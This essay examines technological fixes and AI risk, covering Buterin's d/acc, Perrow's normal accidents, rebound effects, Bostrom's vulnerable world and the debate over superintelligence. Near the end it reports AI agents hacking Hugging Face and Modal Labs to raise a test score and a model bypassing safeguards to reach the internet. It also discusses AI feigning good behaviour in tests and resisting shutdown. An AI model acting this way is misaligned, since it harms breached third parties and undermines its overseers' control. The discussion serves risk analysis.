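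His answer in 2025 began with legal liability, which would let victims sue for harm caused by an AI system. He would hold users liable because they decide what the system does. He would also hold liable the companies that build it or offer it as a service, because users may have no money to pay damages. More unusually, he would consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hacks it and uses it to do serious harm. This would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines in advance.

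Liability is limited because a company can lose only what it owns. If a project has a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, its expected cost to society is $1 trillion, but the expected loss to a company worth $500 billion is only $5 billion. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Buterin also concedes that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

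If he were convinced that a stronger measure was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would put a special chip in industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. A signature would work for every machine or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Laptops and phones would be unaffected.

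If the computing power that goes into the largest AI models grows fourfold each year, a 90% cut would undo about 20 months of growth, and a 99% cut about 40 months. Such a cut would make it harder to run many copies of those models at once, though companies would keep the models they had already trained and the methods they had discovered. Buterin thinks a cut of this size could decide whether people win a fast-moving struggle with a hostile AI.

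The proposal fits awkwardly with the rest of d/acc, whose supporters distrust central control. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. The all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but not blackmail or a bad decision. Replacing the hardware already in use would also take years.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. They would give people time to build defences against the ways a hostile AI might take over, such as hacking, engineered plagues and persuasion. He relied on the same defences in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI destroys humanity within a few years. In the long run, he hopes that people will become more capable themselves, through AI tools that work closely with them and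 eventually through devices that connect brains to computers.

### Can people tell defence from offence?

Many technologies can be used both to protect and to harm. Nielsen gives the example of President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. A country with such a shield may be more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, even though the shield looks purely defensive. Brain-computer devices might help people keep up with AI, but might also let companies and governments influence what people think. Some see geoengineering as protection against climate change, while Bostrom has warned against developing forms of it that would let one person alter the planet's climate.

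Buterin replies that "freedom" is also hard to define at the edges, but that people can still usefully pursue it. This is a fair answer when the choice is clear, as between air filters and nerve gas. It helps less with disputed proposals, because a funder who misjudges one may fund the danger she wants to prevent.

Even technology that seems clearly protective can cause unexpected harm. Nielsen offers flame-retardant building materials as a clear example of technology that reduces risk. For decades, manufacturers added the chemical HBCD to building insulation to stop it from burning. HBCD turned out to be toxic and to build up in living things, and in 2013 governments agreed to phase it out under an international treaty.

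The ambiguity is much smaller for passive defences, which make a target harder to damage. It's hard to attack anyone with an air filter, a backup water supply or well-tested software. Missile shields and Drexler's nanomachines are active defences. They have to find something and destroy it, so they can also destroy the wrong thing. Joy's objection is therefore much stronger against active defences than against most of what Buterin wants to fund.

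### Can people predict the order?

Differential development requires some idea of what is coming, and its history is discouraging. In 2000, Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. As of 2026, nobody has built either the runaway replicators or the shield against them. In the same 2002 passage that recommended vaccines, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", partly because it would help people build defences against nanotechnology sooner. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether such judgements simply follow whatever danger people are talking about at the time.

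Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes foresee enough to act, and that it can still be worth changing the balance after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Clean energy, for example, is useful even though it arrived long after coal. Acting late works for harms that build up slowly, but not for a weapon that could kill everyone the first time someone used it.

A better reply is to choose defences that are useful even if the forecast is wrong. Clean indoor air protects people from flu and natural pandemics as well as engineered viruses, so it would be worth having even if no engineered virus ever came. This is close to what Wildavsky meant by resilience. Nielsen recommends having independent judges from different backgrounds keep reassessing which technologies are protective.

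Nielsen's more serious worry is about "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. Nobody knows whether any exist. If they do, Nielsen thinks the only sensible protection is not to discover them, and d/acc has no method for that, which leaves him with Joy's relinquishment and all of its difficulties.

### Who would pay for it?

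Markets are good at producing some kinds of safety. After the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered a series of crashes, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and refuse to fly. In his 2024 notes, Nielsen argues that this "safety loop" works when a product visibly and immediately harms its buyers. It works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people who never bought the product, as is the case for most of the dangers in this debate.

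Nielsen, like Nordhaus, is struck by how small a share of their work's value inventors earn. He thinks the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin had already said that maximising profit wouldn't produce the right technologies, but Nielsen complains that Buterin didn't explain how to change the market so that safety is profitable.

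Buterin has since concentrated on new ways to fund public goods, meaning goods that benefit everyone, whether or not they pay for them. In quadratic funding, the method behind Gitcoin Grants, a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people giving $1 each would bring a project $10,000, while one person giving $100 would bring it $100, so the method rewards broad support. Buterin acknowledges that quadratic funding has become a popularity contest that neglects useful background work.

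His newer method, "deep funding", asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them, which suggests that people are bad at judging total value. AI models then estimate the answers to the comparisons the jurors had no time to make, and the system gives most weight to the models whose answers best match the jurors' own.

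This may divide money more sensibly, but somebody still has to provide it. Liability would help a little by giving companies a reason to buy protection. Otherwise the programme depends on governments and donors, as public goods usually do.

### What d/acc had produced by 2026

In 2021, Buterin unexpectedly came into a fortune in Shiba Inu coins, a cryptocurrency. Balvi, the programme's main biological fund, began with some of the proceeds. It has since paid for research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, air-quality monitoring in India and Sri Lanka, open-source vaccines, cheap tests, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of epidemics. In January 2025, Buterin also reported a first d/acc conference day and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity documents. Later that year, Google added such proofs to its digital wallet so that people could prove their age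 without revealing their identity.

Of the tools on Buterin's list, Community Notes has spread the furthest. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers with a similar system. Community Notes is also one of the few tools on the list whose effects researchers have measured on a large scale. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts of a misleading post on X fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note arrived.

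Twitter started testing Community Notes in 2021, two years before Buterin coined the name d/acc, so it didn't originate in the d/acc programme. Neither did secure phone chips or prediction markets. The programme has mostly added money for neglected projects and contact between people who didn't know of each other's work. Buterin says in *d/acc* that the leading projects in most of the programme's fields, including vaccines, are still proprietary.

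He does not claim that any of these projects has stopped an outbreak. No one has come close to his target of a vaccine within a month. Scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, and the first Western regulators did not authorise a vaccine until December.

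## The case that technical fixes move or breed problems

Vaccines and air filters protect people without requiring them to live differently. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought this was technology's great advantage in solving social problems. According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), he coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. Weinberg argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966) that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that harm society, so solving it means persuading many people to change. A technical problem takes far fewer decisions. For example, once President Roosevelt had decided to build an atomic bomb, organising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple.

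One of Weinberg's examples was birth control. A woman who takes the pill has to remember it every day, and even if she remembers 99% of the time, she will miss three or four days a year. A woman who uses an intrauterine device (IUD) only has to accept it once. Weinberg also agreed with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that safer cars would reduce deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully. He credited the hydrogen bomb with making large wars less likely, because it made them suicidal.

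Weinberg proposed desalination for water shortages. Cities had usually piped in water from elsewhere, which he called stealing, but taking water from the sea deprives nobody. He expected huge nuclear-powered desalination plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually water cheap enough for farming. Desalination spread, but mostly without nuclear power, and the water is still too expensive for most crops. The IUD required only one decision from the patient, but it also depended on a working health service. India's IUD campaign, which Weinberg thought was going well, ran into trouble within a few years because many women suffered bleeding or pain and got little follow-up care.

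Weinberg admitted that technical fixes tend to be incomplete and to "replace one social problem with another". He agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, by which he meant changing people's behaviour through law, education and persuasion. He claimed only that fixes give society more options and more time, which is much more modest than Andreessen's view. Most of the critics' arguments are about the drawbacks of gaining time this way.

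### Revenge effects

The historian Edward Tenner used the term "revenge effects" for unforeseen results that create new problems or undo a solution. CAP, a policy research centre in Munich, recounts one of his cases in a review of his book *Why Things Bite Back* (1996). Over three years in the early 1990s, automatic alarms in Philadelphia called the police 157,000 times, and all but 3,000 were false alarms. Answering the false alarms took up the equivalent of 58 full-time officers. The alarm systems protected their owners, but Tenner thought they might have increased crime elsewhere by keeping the police busy.

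That last step is a guess, since the figures show wasted police time, not extra burglaries. In 2000, Salt Lake City began requiring a private guard to check a burglar alarm before the police would come, and alarm calls to its police fell by about 90%. This remedy was a rule rather than a technical fix, and a better alarm might have taken much longer.

Other fixes move a problem to someone else. Air conditioning cools subway passengers by pumping heat out of the carriages, which can make the platforms as much as 10°F hotter. Tenner didn't conclude that technology does more harm than good. According to another review, *Why Things Bite Back* in Invention & Technology, he rejected both the idea that technology is leading to catastrophe and the idea that good management can fully control its effects.

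### Safety devices that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that adding warnings and safeguards can create new kinds of accident. His theory depends on two properties of a system. In a system with interactive complexity, the parts affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee. In a system with tight coupling, one failure quickly sets off the next, with little slack to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually stand in for a sick lecturer. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can easily understand how it fails. A nuclear plant has both properties, so Perrow expected that small failures there would sooner or later combine into a serious accident, however hard people tried to prevent it.

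Each safeguard is another part that can fail. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh part adds ten more. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures together melted over half of the reactor core. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, one was the failure of a newly installed safety device, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

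*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes a simpler case at Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Late in the design, someone worried that molten fuel from a meltdown might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Engineers therefore added six metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with thin zirconium sheets to protect them from the heat. Two of the sheets came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the flow of coolant. In October 1966, these parts, added to make a meltdown less dangerous, caused two fuel elements to partly melt. Fermi 1 was a breeder reactor, the type that Weinberg recommended for desalination in an essay published two months later.

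The guides could help only during a meltdown, but their covers could come loose at any time. Let m be the yearly chance of a meltdown without a safety device, s the share of the harm that the device would prevent, and f the yearly chance that the device itself causes an equally bad accident. The device makes the reactor safer only if f < sm, so it has to be more reliable when the danger it guards against is rarer. For example, if a meltdown has a one-in-1,000 chance each year and the device would prevent half of the harm, it must cause such an accident less than once in 2,000 years on average.

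Perrow's theory doesn't imply that most safety devices do harm. *Accidents, Normal* attributes far more accidents to preventable failures of single components, and classes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the *Challenger* shuttle disaster as avoidable mistakes. Engineers can also make a system safer by simplifying it; jet engines, for example, are less complex than the piston engines they replaced. A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely through training and learning from experience. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, and thought Perrow's explained them better.

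### Savings and protections that people use up

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. Economists now call the lost savings "rebound":

rebound = (1 − actual saving / expected saving) × 100%

The rebound effect is the share of expected energy savings lost because greater efficiency leads people to use more energy. At 100%, the savings disappear, and above 100%, efficiency increases total use, as Jevons thought it had for coal. The owner of a more efficient car may drive further, which is direct rebound, or spend the money she saves on a flight, which is indirect rebound.

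Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021) and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. Slides on the review from the British Institute of Energy Economics (BIEE, 2021) give an average rebound of 58% across 21 studies that simulated whole economies, and 71% across 12 other studies. With a rebound of 58%, an improvement that should cut energy use by 10% cuts it by 4.2%. The effect also seems to grow with time. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which rebound was 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run.

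These numbers are uncertain because rebound across a whole economy is extremely hard to measure, and many of them come from models. If they are roughly right, efficiency usually saves some energy, but less than people hope. Some of the rebound is also a benefit, such as a poor family keeping its home warmer.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies Jevons's argument to computing, where more efficient calculation has encouraged bigger models and heavier use, so total energy use has rarely fallen. That may be right, but rising totals alone can't prove it, because people would probably have used more AI anyway as it became more useful.

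Safety measures can also have a rebound effect. In 1982, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and behave more dangerously when a device makes them safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a preprint that extends this idea to AI, cites work linking helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. This link doesn't prove that helmets caused the aggression, or that the aggression cancelled out their benefit.

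Taken literally, Wilde's theory predicts that no safety device lowers the death rate for long. The American road death rate is evidence against that. Between 1966 and 2023, it fell from about 26 to about 12 deaths per 100,000 people a year, even though Americans drove much more. Drivers may have offset some of the added safety by taking more risks, but not all of it.

The effect could be larger when a protection attracts people to a dangerous place. Publishers Weekly's review of *Why Things Bite Back* gives Tenner's example of flood control, which encourages people to settle on land that floods. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%, but people then build six times as much property behind it. The expected yearly damage rises by 20%, and each flood does six times as much damage.

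### Treating symptoms

A fix that relieves a symptom can reduce the pressure to treat the cause. Weinberg reported the complaint that because aqueducts could always bring in more water, cities went on wasting it and never developed a proper water policy.

In *The Dangerous Appeal of Tech*, Jasanoff (2021) contrasted the American government's subsidies for vaccine makers with decades of underinvestment in nursing homes and other care for the elderly. Covid killed a great many nursing-home residents, and crowding and staff shortages worsened outbreaks. But governments had neglected these homes long before there was a vaccine, so it's hard to blame the vaccine for the neglect. Withholding it to keep up pressure for reform would also have killed many of the people the reform was meant to help. In 1968, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni had already defended using technology to treat the symptoms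 of social problems (Newberry, *Technological Fix*).

A more convincing worry is that technical fixes compete with other measures for money. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, warns that presenting AI as a cure-all can draw investment and political attention away from measures such as reducing production and consumption. One expert it quotes objects to using AI where a simple statistical query would do with a tenth of the energy.

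### Three rules for choosing fixes

If some fixes work and others don't, it would help to know in advance which is which. Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar, and the economist Richard Nelson proposed three rules in *Nature* in 2008, which Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises:

1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to the solution.
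2. People must be able to judge its effects by clear and fairly uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research is most likely to help when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccination passes all three tests. A vaccine works much the same in a good hospital or a bad one, people can count the cases it prevents, and researchers have been improving vaccines for more than two centuries. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* quotes figures of more than 2.6 million measles deaths in 1963 and about 95,000 in 2017.

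Teaching children to read does not meet Sarewitz and Nelson's rules for technological fixes. They say that no method has dominated for long and that there is no compelling evidence of improvement, even over a century. They may be too harsh, because many researchers now think the evidence for phonics (teaching the links between letters and sounds) is strong. But phonics works only if schools train teachers to use it well, so the results depend mostly on things outside the technology.

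A technical fix that meets the rules may not stay successful. Pielke points out that vaccines work so well that many people have never seen the diseases they prevent, which makes the benefit harder to notice. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 cases of measles, its most in over three decades, largely among unvaccinated people.

In *The Vaccine Exception*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sarewitz later warned against drawing general lessons from vaccines, calling them "an exception, not an exemplar". His claim counts against the strong view, which allows no exceptions.

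### Do the alternatives work better?

An optimist can accept all these mechanisms and still argue that the new problem is often much smaller than the old one, as with the side effects of vaccines. People can also undo some fixes, as Fermi 1's owners did when they removed the guides. Critics can cite leaded petrol and ozone-destroying refrigerants as counterexamples, but each case has to be weighed separately. Tenner collected failures much as Andreessen collected successes, and nobody can tell from either list how often fixes succeed. The critics have good evidence that fixes suit only some problems and usually have more drawbacks than their promoters expect, but they haven't shown that fixes fail in general.

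Attempts to change behaviour also have a mixed record, and they have revenge effects too. The United States banned alcohol in 1920, which handed a large business to gangsters, and repealed the ban thirteen years later. Pielke argues similarly that lockdowns and mask rules divided people during Covid, while vaccines offered a way out. Political agreements can be just as difficult. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation* sets out the argument that climate negotiations are a fight over who bears the cost, and that clean energy cheaper than fossil fuels would make that fight unnecessary.

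Often the best remedy combines a device with a rule. In 1983, nearly every American car had seat belts, but only about 14% of drivers wore them. States then began to require people to wear them, and today about 90% do.

### The same criticism of AI safety

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Perrow's ideas to AI. Developers test models on benchmarks, train them to behave as intended and add filters that block dangerous answers. Kroll and colleagues say that these measures are necessary but improve only the components, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. One health-care model used past spending to estimate how sick patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias.

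Their recommendations are largely organisational, such as giving senior staff responsibility for safety and rewarding employees who look for faults. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also argues that people can design safety only into whole systems, not into AI models alone. But organisations can fail too. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI company could complete every safety process and still cause a catastrophe. One of their precedents is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with new software that could push its nose down. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two of the planes, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing's technical fix was to make the software compare two sensors, but regulators also grounded the fleet and required new pilot training.

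Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, criticises the central technical fix for misaligned AI. He argues that human values conflict and change, partly because of AI itself, so there is no single fixed target to align a system with. Even with a clear target, no general method can verify that a complex system will meet it in every situation. Rare failures also add up, since a system that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail a thousand times a day. Systems that are each aligned may still do harm together, for example by competing.

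The proofs Großmann cites about verification are other researchers' work and concern the worst case, so they don't show that any particular AI system is unsafe. People rely on software to fly aircraft even though no general method can verify every computer program. But that software has a narrow job and a clear specification, while the goal "act in accordance with human values" is closer to teaching children to read. Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk, but thinks it should complement political and institutional measures.

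Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI as so new that traditional safety methods don't apply, and they think worries about hypothetical future systems distract from the risks of real ones. They hold up industries such as aviation, which learned from its crashes, as examples to follow. But people can follow that example with AI only if they survive the early accidents.

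## The case that superintelligent AI is an exception

Most of the successes that optimists cite happened because people noticed a harm, found its cause and fixed it. Someone can accept that record and still doubt that it extends to superintelligence, because one mistake there might leave nobody to fix it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish disasters that people can recover from, such as the Black Death, from those that they can only prevent.

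### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

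Bostrom's main example is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. But suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If a government had banned nuclear physics, its physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found the secret anyway. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause such destruction whatever the penalty, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

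Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation, Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

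Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

- "Easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that a few fanatics can devastate civilisation.
- "Safe first strike": a few powerful actors gain a strong reason to cause mass destruction, as two nuclear powers would if whichever attacked first could disarm the other.
- "Worse global warming": a great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a disaster.
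- "Surprising strangelets": an invention has a hidden flaw and destroys civilisation by accident. The name comes from the idea that a physics experiment might convert the Earth into "strange matter".

Superintelligence could be dangerous in more than one of these ways. Companies or countries that fear falling behind may build it even though they know the risk, for much the same reason that a nuclear power might strike first. An unnoticed error could also lead to disaster. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Twelve years earlier, Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom points out that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the calculation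 about the bomb's yield and not the one about the atmosphere.

### The price of Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom doesn't expect people to stop inventing, and doubts that making them kinder would help much. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5% or 10%, because one person with a powerful enough weapon could do it. A general solution would require policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to stop any state. He estimates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its output if the "freedom tags" he imagines cost about $140 per person a year.

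He acknowledges that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Waiting until the danger was obvious would also be hard, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only days before the first attack. People would therefore have to risk permanent tyranny to guard against an invention that may not exist.

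*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further, arguing that worldwide surveillance wouldn't help even if the urn does contain black balls. The argument has some merit, since governments, not lone fanatics, built the arsenals that can already devastate civilisation. Bostrom himself notes that states with more control over their citizens have fought bloodier wars.

The economist Robin Hanson, in his own *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. People often claim this about guns, germs, hacking and much else, but he has yet to see a data series that shows it. This is a good objection to the claim that the trend is under way, but a weaker one to Bostrom's hypothesis, which could be true because of a single invention with no predecessors in any data series. Hanson also warns that planning around extreme cases leads to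 bad policy, just as hard cases make bad law, and Bostrom's remedy illustrates why.

### The arithmetic of survival

If each dangerous invention carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance falls below half at the 69th invention and to 37% at the 100th. With p at 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving all 100.

The calculation assumes that p never changes. If people learned quickly enough to halve the risk with each new invention, starting from 1%, the risks would add up to only about 2%, however many inventions followed. So whether a small risk per invention eventually dooms humanity depends on how quickly people get better at avoiding it.

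In November 2026, Amodei made a similar point about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that developers are rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how they build AI and how societies govern it. This is surely right, but it leaves open how far careful work can reduce the risk. Amodei thinks the right choices can make it very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Zvi accepts the claim only for today's systems, where safeguards do solve most of the problems.

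### What past survival proves

Humanity's survival of its many past inventions, which an optimist might cite in reply, is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, even taken at face value. If each of 100 past inventions had carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of surviving them all. At 3% each, the chance would have been about 5%. Surviving 100 inventions is therefore good evidence against large risks per invention, but not against a risk of 1%.

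Humanity's record of survival may also be misleading. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described a bias they called the "anthropic shadow". People can look back at history only if humanity has survived, so they will find no human extinction in their past whether the risk was high or low.

If 100 planets like ours each had a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten, about 50 would suffer the disaster and 45 of those would lose all their inhabitants. That would leave 55 inhabited planets, only five of which would have the disaster in their records. Historians who pooled these records would estimate the chance of the disaster at five in 55, or 9%, when it was really 50%. More generally, if a disaster has probability P and kills everyone with probability Q, survivors will find it in a share P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ) of their histories, so they underestimate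 it more the deadlier it is.

Survival may still be evidence that the danger was low, however. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The man could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. Similarly, suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that nuclear weapons had a 10% or a 90% chance of ending humanity within 80 years. Having survived, she should now be 90% confident in the lower figure. Philosophers still argue about how to treat such cases, but our inability to observe our own extinction seems a better reason to distrust a simple count of past disasters than to ignore survival altogether.

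Survivorship bias also hides only the disasters that leave no survivors. If technology regularly came close to ending civilisation, we should expect to find many disasters that killed, say, a tenth of humanity, but there are none in the record of the past century.

Nobody has ever built a machine much cleverer than people, so the record of past technologies contains no direct evidence about whether humanity would survive one. The record can help only if superintelligence resembles those technologies in the ways that made them possible to fix.

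### An opponent that adapts

Unlike more familiar dangers, a superintelligent opponent could study each defence, predict the next one and look for a method that the defenders had never considered. A fix that worked against every attack people could think of might still fail. Smog doesn't react when engineers fit catalytic converters to cars. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but they don't plan it. Human criminals plan, but they are no cleverer as a group than the people trying to stop them.

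This matters only if the system would work against people. Andreessen argues that it wouldn't, because machines don't come to life and decide to kill us. Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* explains why machines wouldn't have to do either to work against people. It defends the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding ways to reach a goal, and this skill doesn't determine what the goal is. For example, a programmer could make a chess program try to lose as fast as possible, using the same search ability as before.

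Bostrom added that the same intermediate steps help with many goals. A system can usually achieve more of its goal if it has more money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off. A misaligned AI could therefore resist its makers without hating them, being conscious or wishing to live.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right, but even if it did, it might not care. A stronger objection is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaving well rather than picking their goals at random, so intelligence and decent goals may tend to go together in practice. The thesis means we can't rely on intelligence alone to make an AI good, but it doesn't show that misaligned AI is likely.

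According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked another company, Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this. The agents had become good at finding ways to reach a goal, but the goal they pursued wasn't quite the one their makers had in mind. This gives some support to the worry that AI could try to take control, though a drive to score well on one test is far from a lasting plan to do that.

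### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most pessimistic version of the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems by training them, and that nobody can tell from the result what the system will pursue. Developers can test a weak system as often as they like, because a failure does limited damage. But at some point they will build one that could defeat humanity if it tried. Their methods must then work on a kind of system they have never been tested on, and if they fail, there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky calls this the "first critical try".

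More testing beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the tests take place while the system is too weak to win a conflict with humans. At that stage it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once it can win. An employer has the same difficulty judging whether a bookkeeper who has only handled petty cash would steal a million dollars. The problem is harder with a superintelligent AI, which would be cleverer than everyone checking it.

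Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning superintelligent AI to building space probes, which engineers can't bring back for repair. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The engineers were competent and had launched many probes before. But plenty of probes have worked the first time, so having only one attempt doesn't make failure certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster because they also believe that alignment is far harder than spaceflight and that present methods are nowhere near good enough.

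### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of this case. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously but over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from putting it to use. Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and armies to adopt AI even more slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm, and to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work.

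They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a very capable system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and can shut it off. None of this requires its goals to be perfectly aligned. They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's defences against hacking, disease and other harms, whatever the source of the attack. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers because this creates single points of failure, which is also a good objection to Bostrom's world government.

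The essay is convincing about hospitals but less so about the companies that build AI, which can use a new model on the day they finish training it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. If AI systems also take over much of the work of building their successors, the most dangerous use of AI will be the one with the shortest delay between development and use. Resilience, like Wildavsky's version of it, works only if enough of society survives to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no system will suddenly gain the power to cause damage society could not recover from, and much of the disagreement depends on whether that is true.

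### Learning on the way

Others expect superintelligence but think it will arrive gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has long been the best-known defender of this view. In 2018 he proposed counting the change as gradual if the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. In that case, people would see AI systems deceive, cheat and break things while those systems were still too weak to do irreparable harm.

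A rough calculation shows how much gradual progress could help. Suppose there are ten generations of AI between now and superintelligence, and a 5% chance at each one that existing safety methods stop working. The chance of at least one failure is about 40%. If people can repair any failure in the first nine generations, only a failure at the tenth is fatal, and the risk falls to 5%. Gradual progress narrows the gap between the last safe test and the critical try but doesn't eliminate it.

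The view depends on people seeing failures and learning from them. The July attack was visible, and OpenAI paused some of its work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that by September another internal OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. Two months was evidently too short to fix the problem, and a more capable system might hide its failures better.

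The case also depends on how fast AI advances. In November 2026, Christiano warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if present trends continue, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. This was a warning rather than a forecast, but if it's right, people may have only a few more chances to learn from weaker systems.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories believed that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and saw a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, but did not ask for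 an immediate one. Buterin's proposed cut in computing power would be an extreme example of such a tool.

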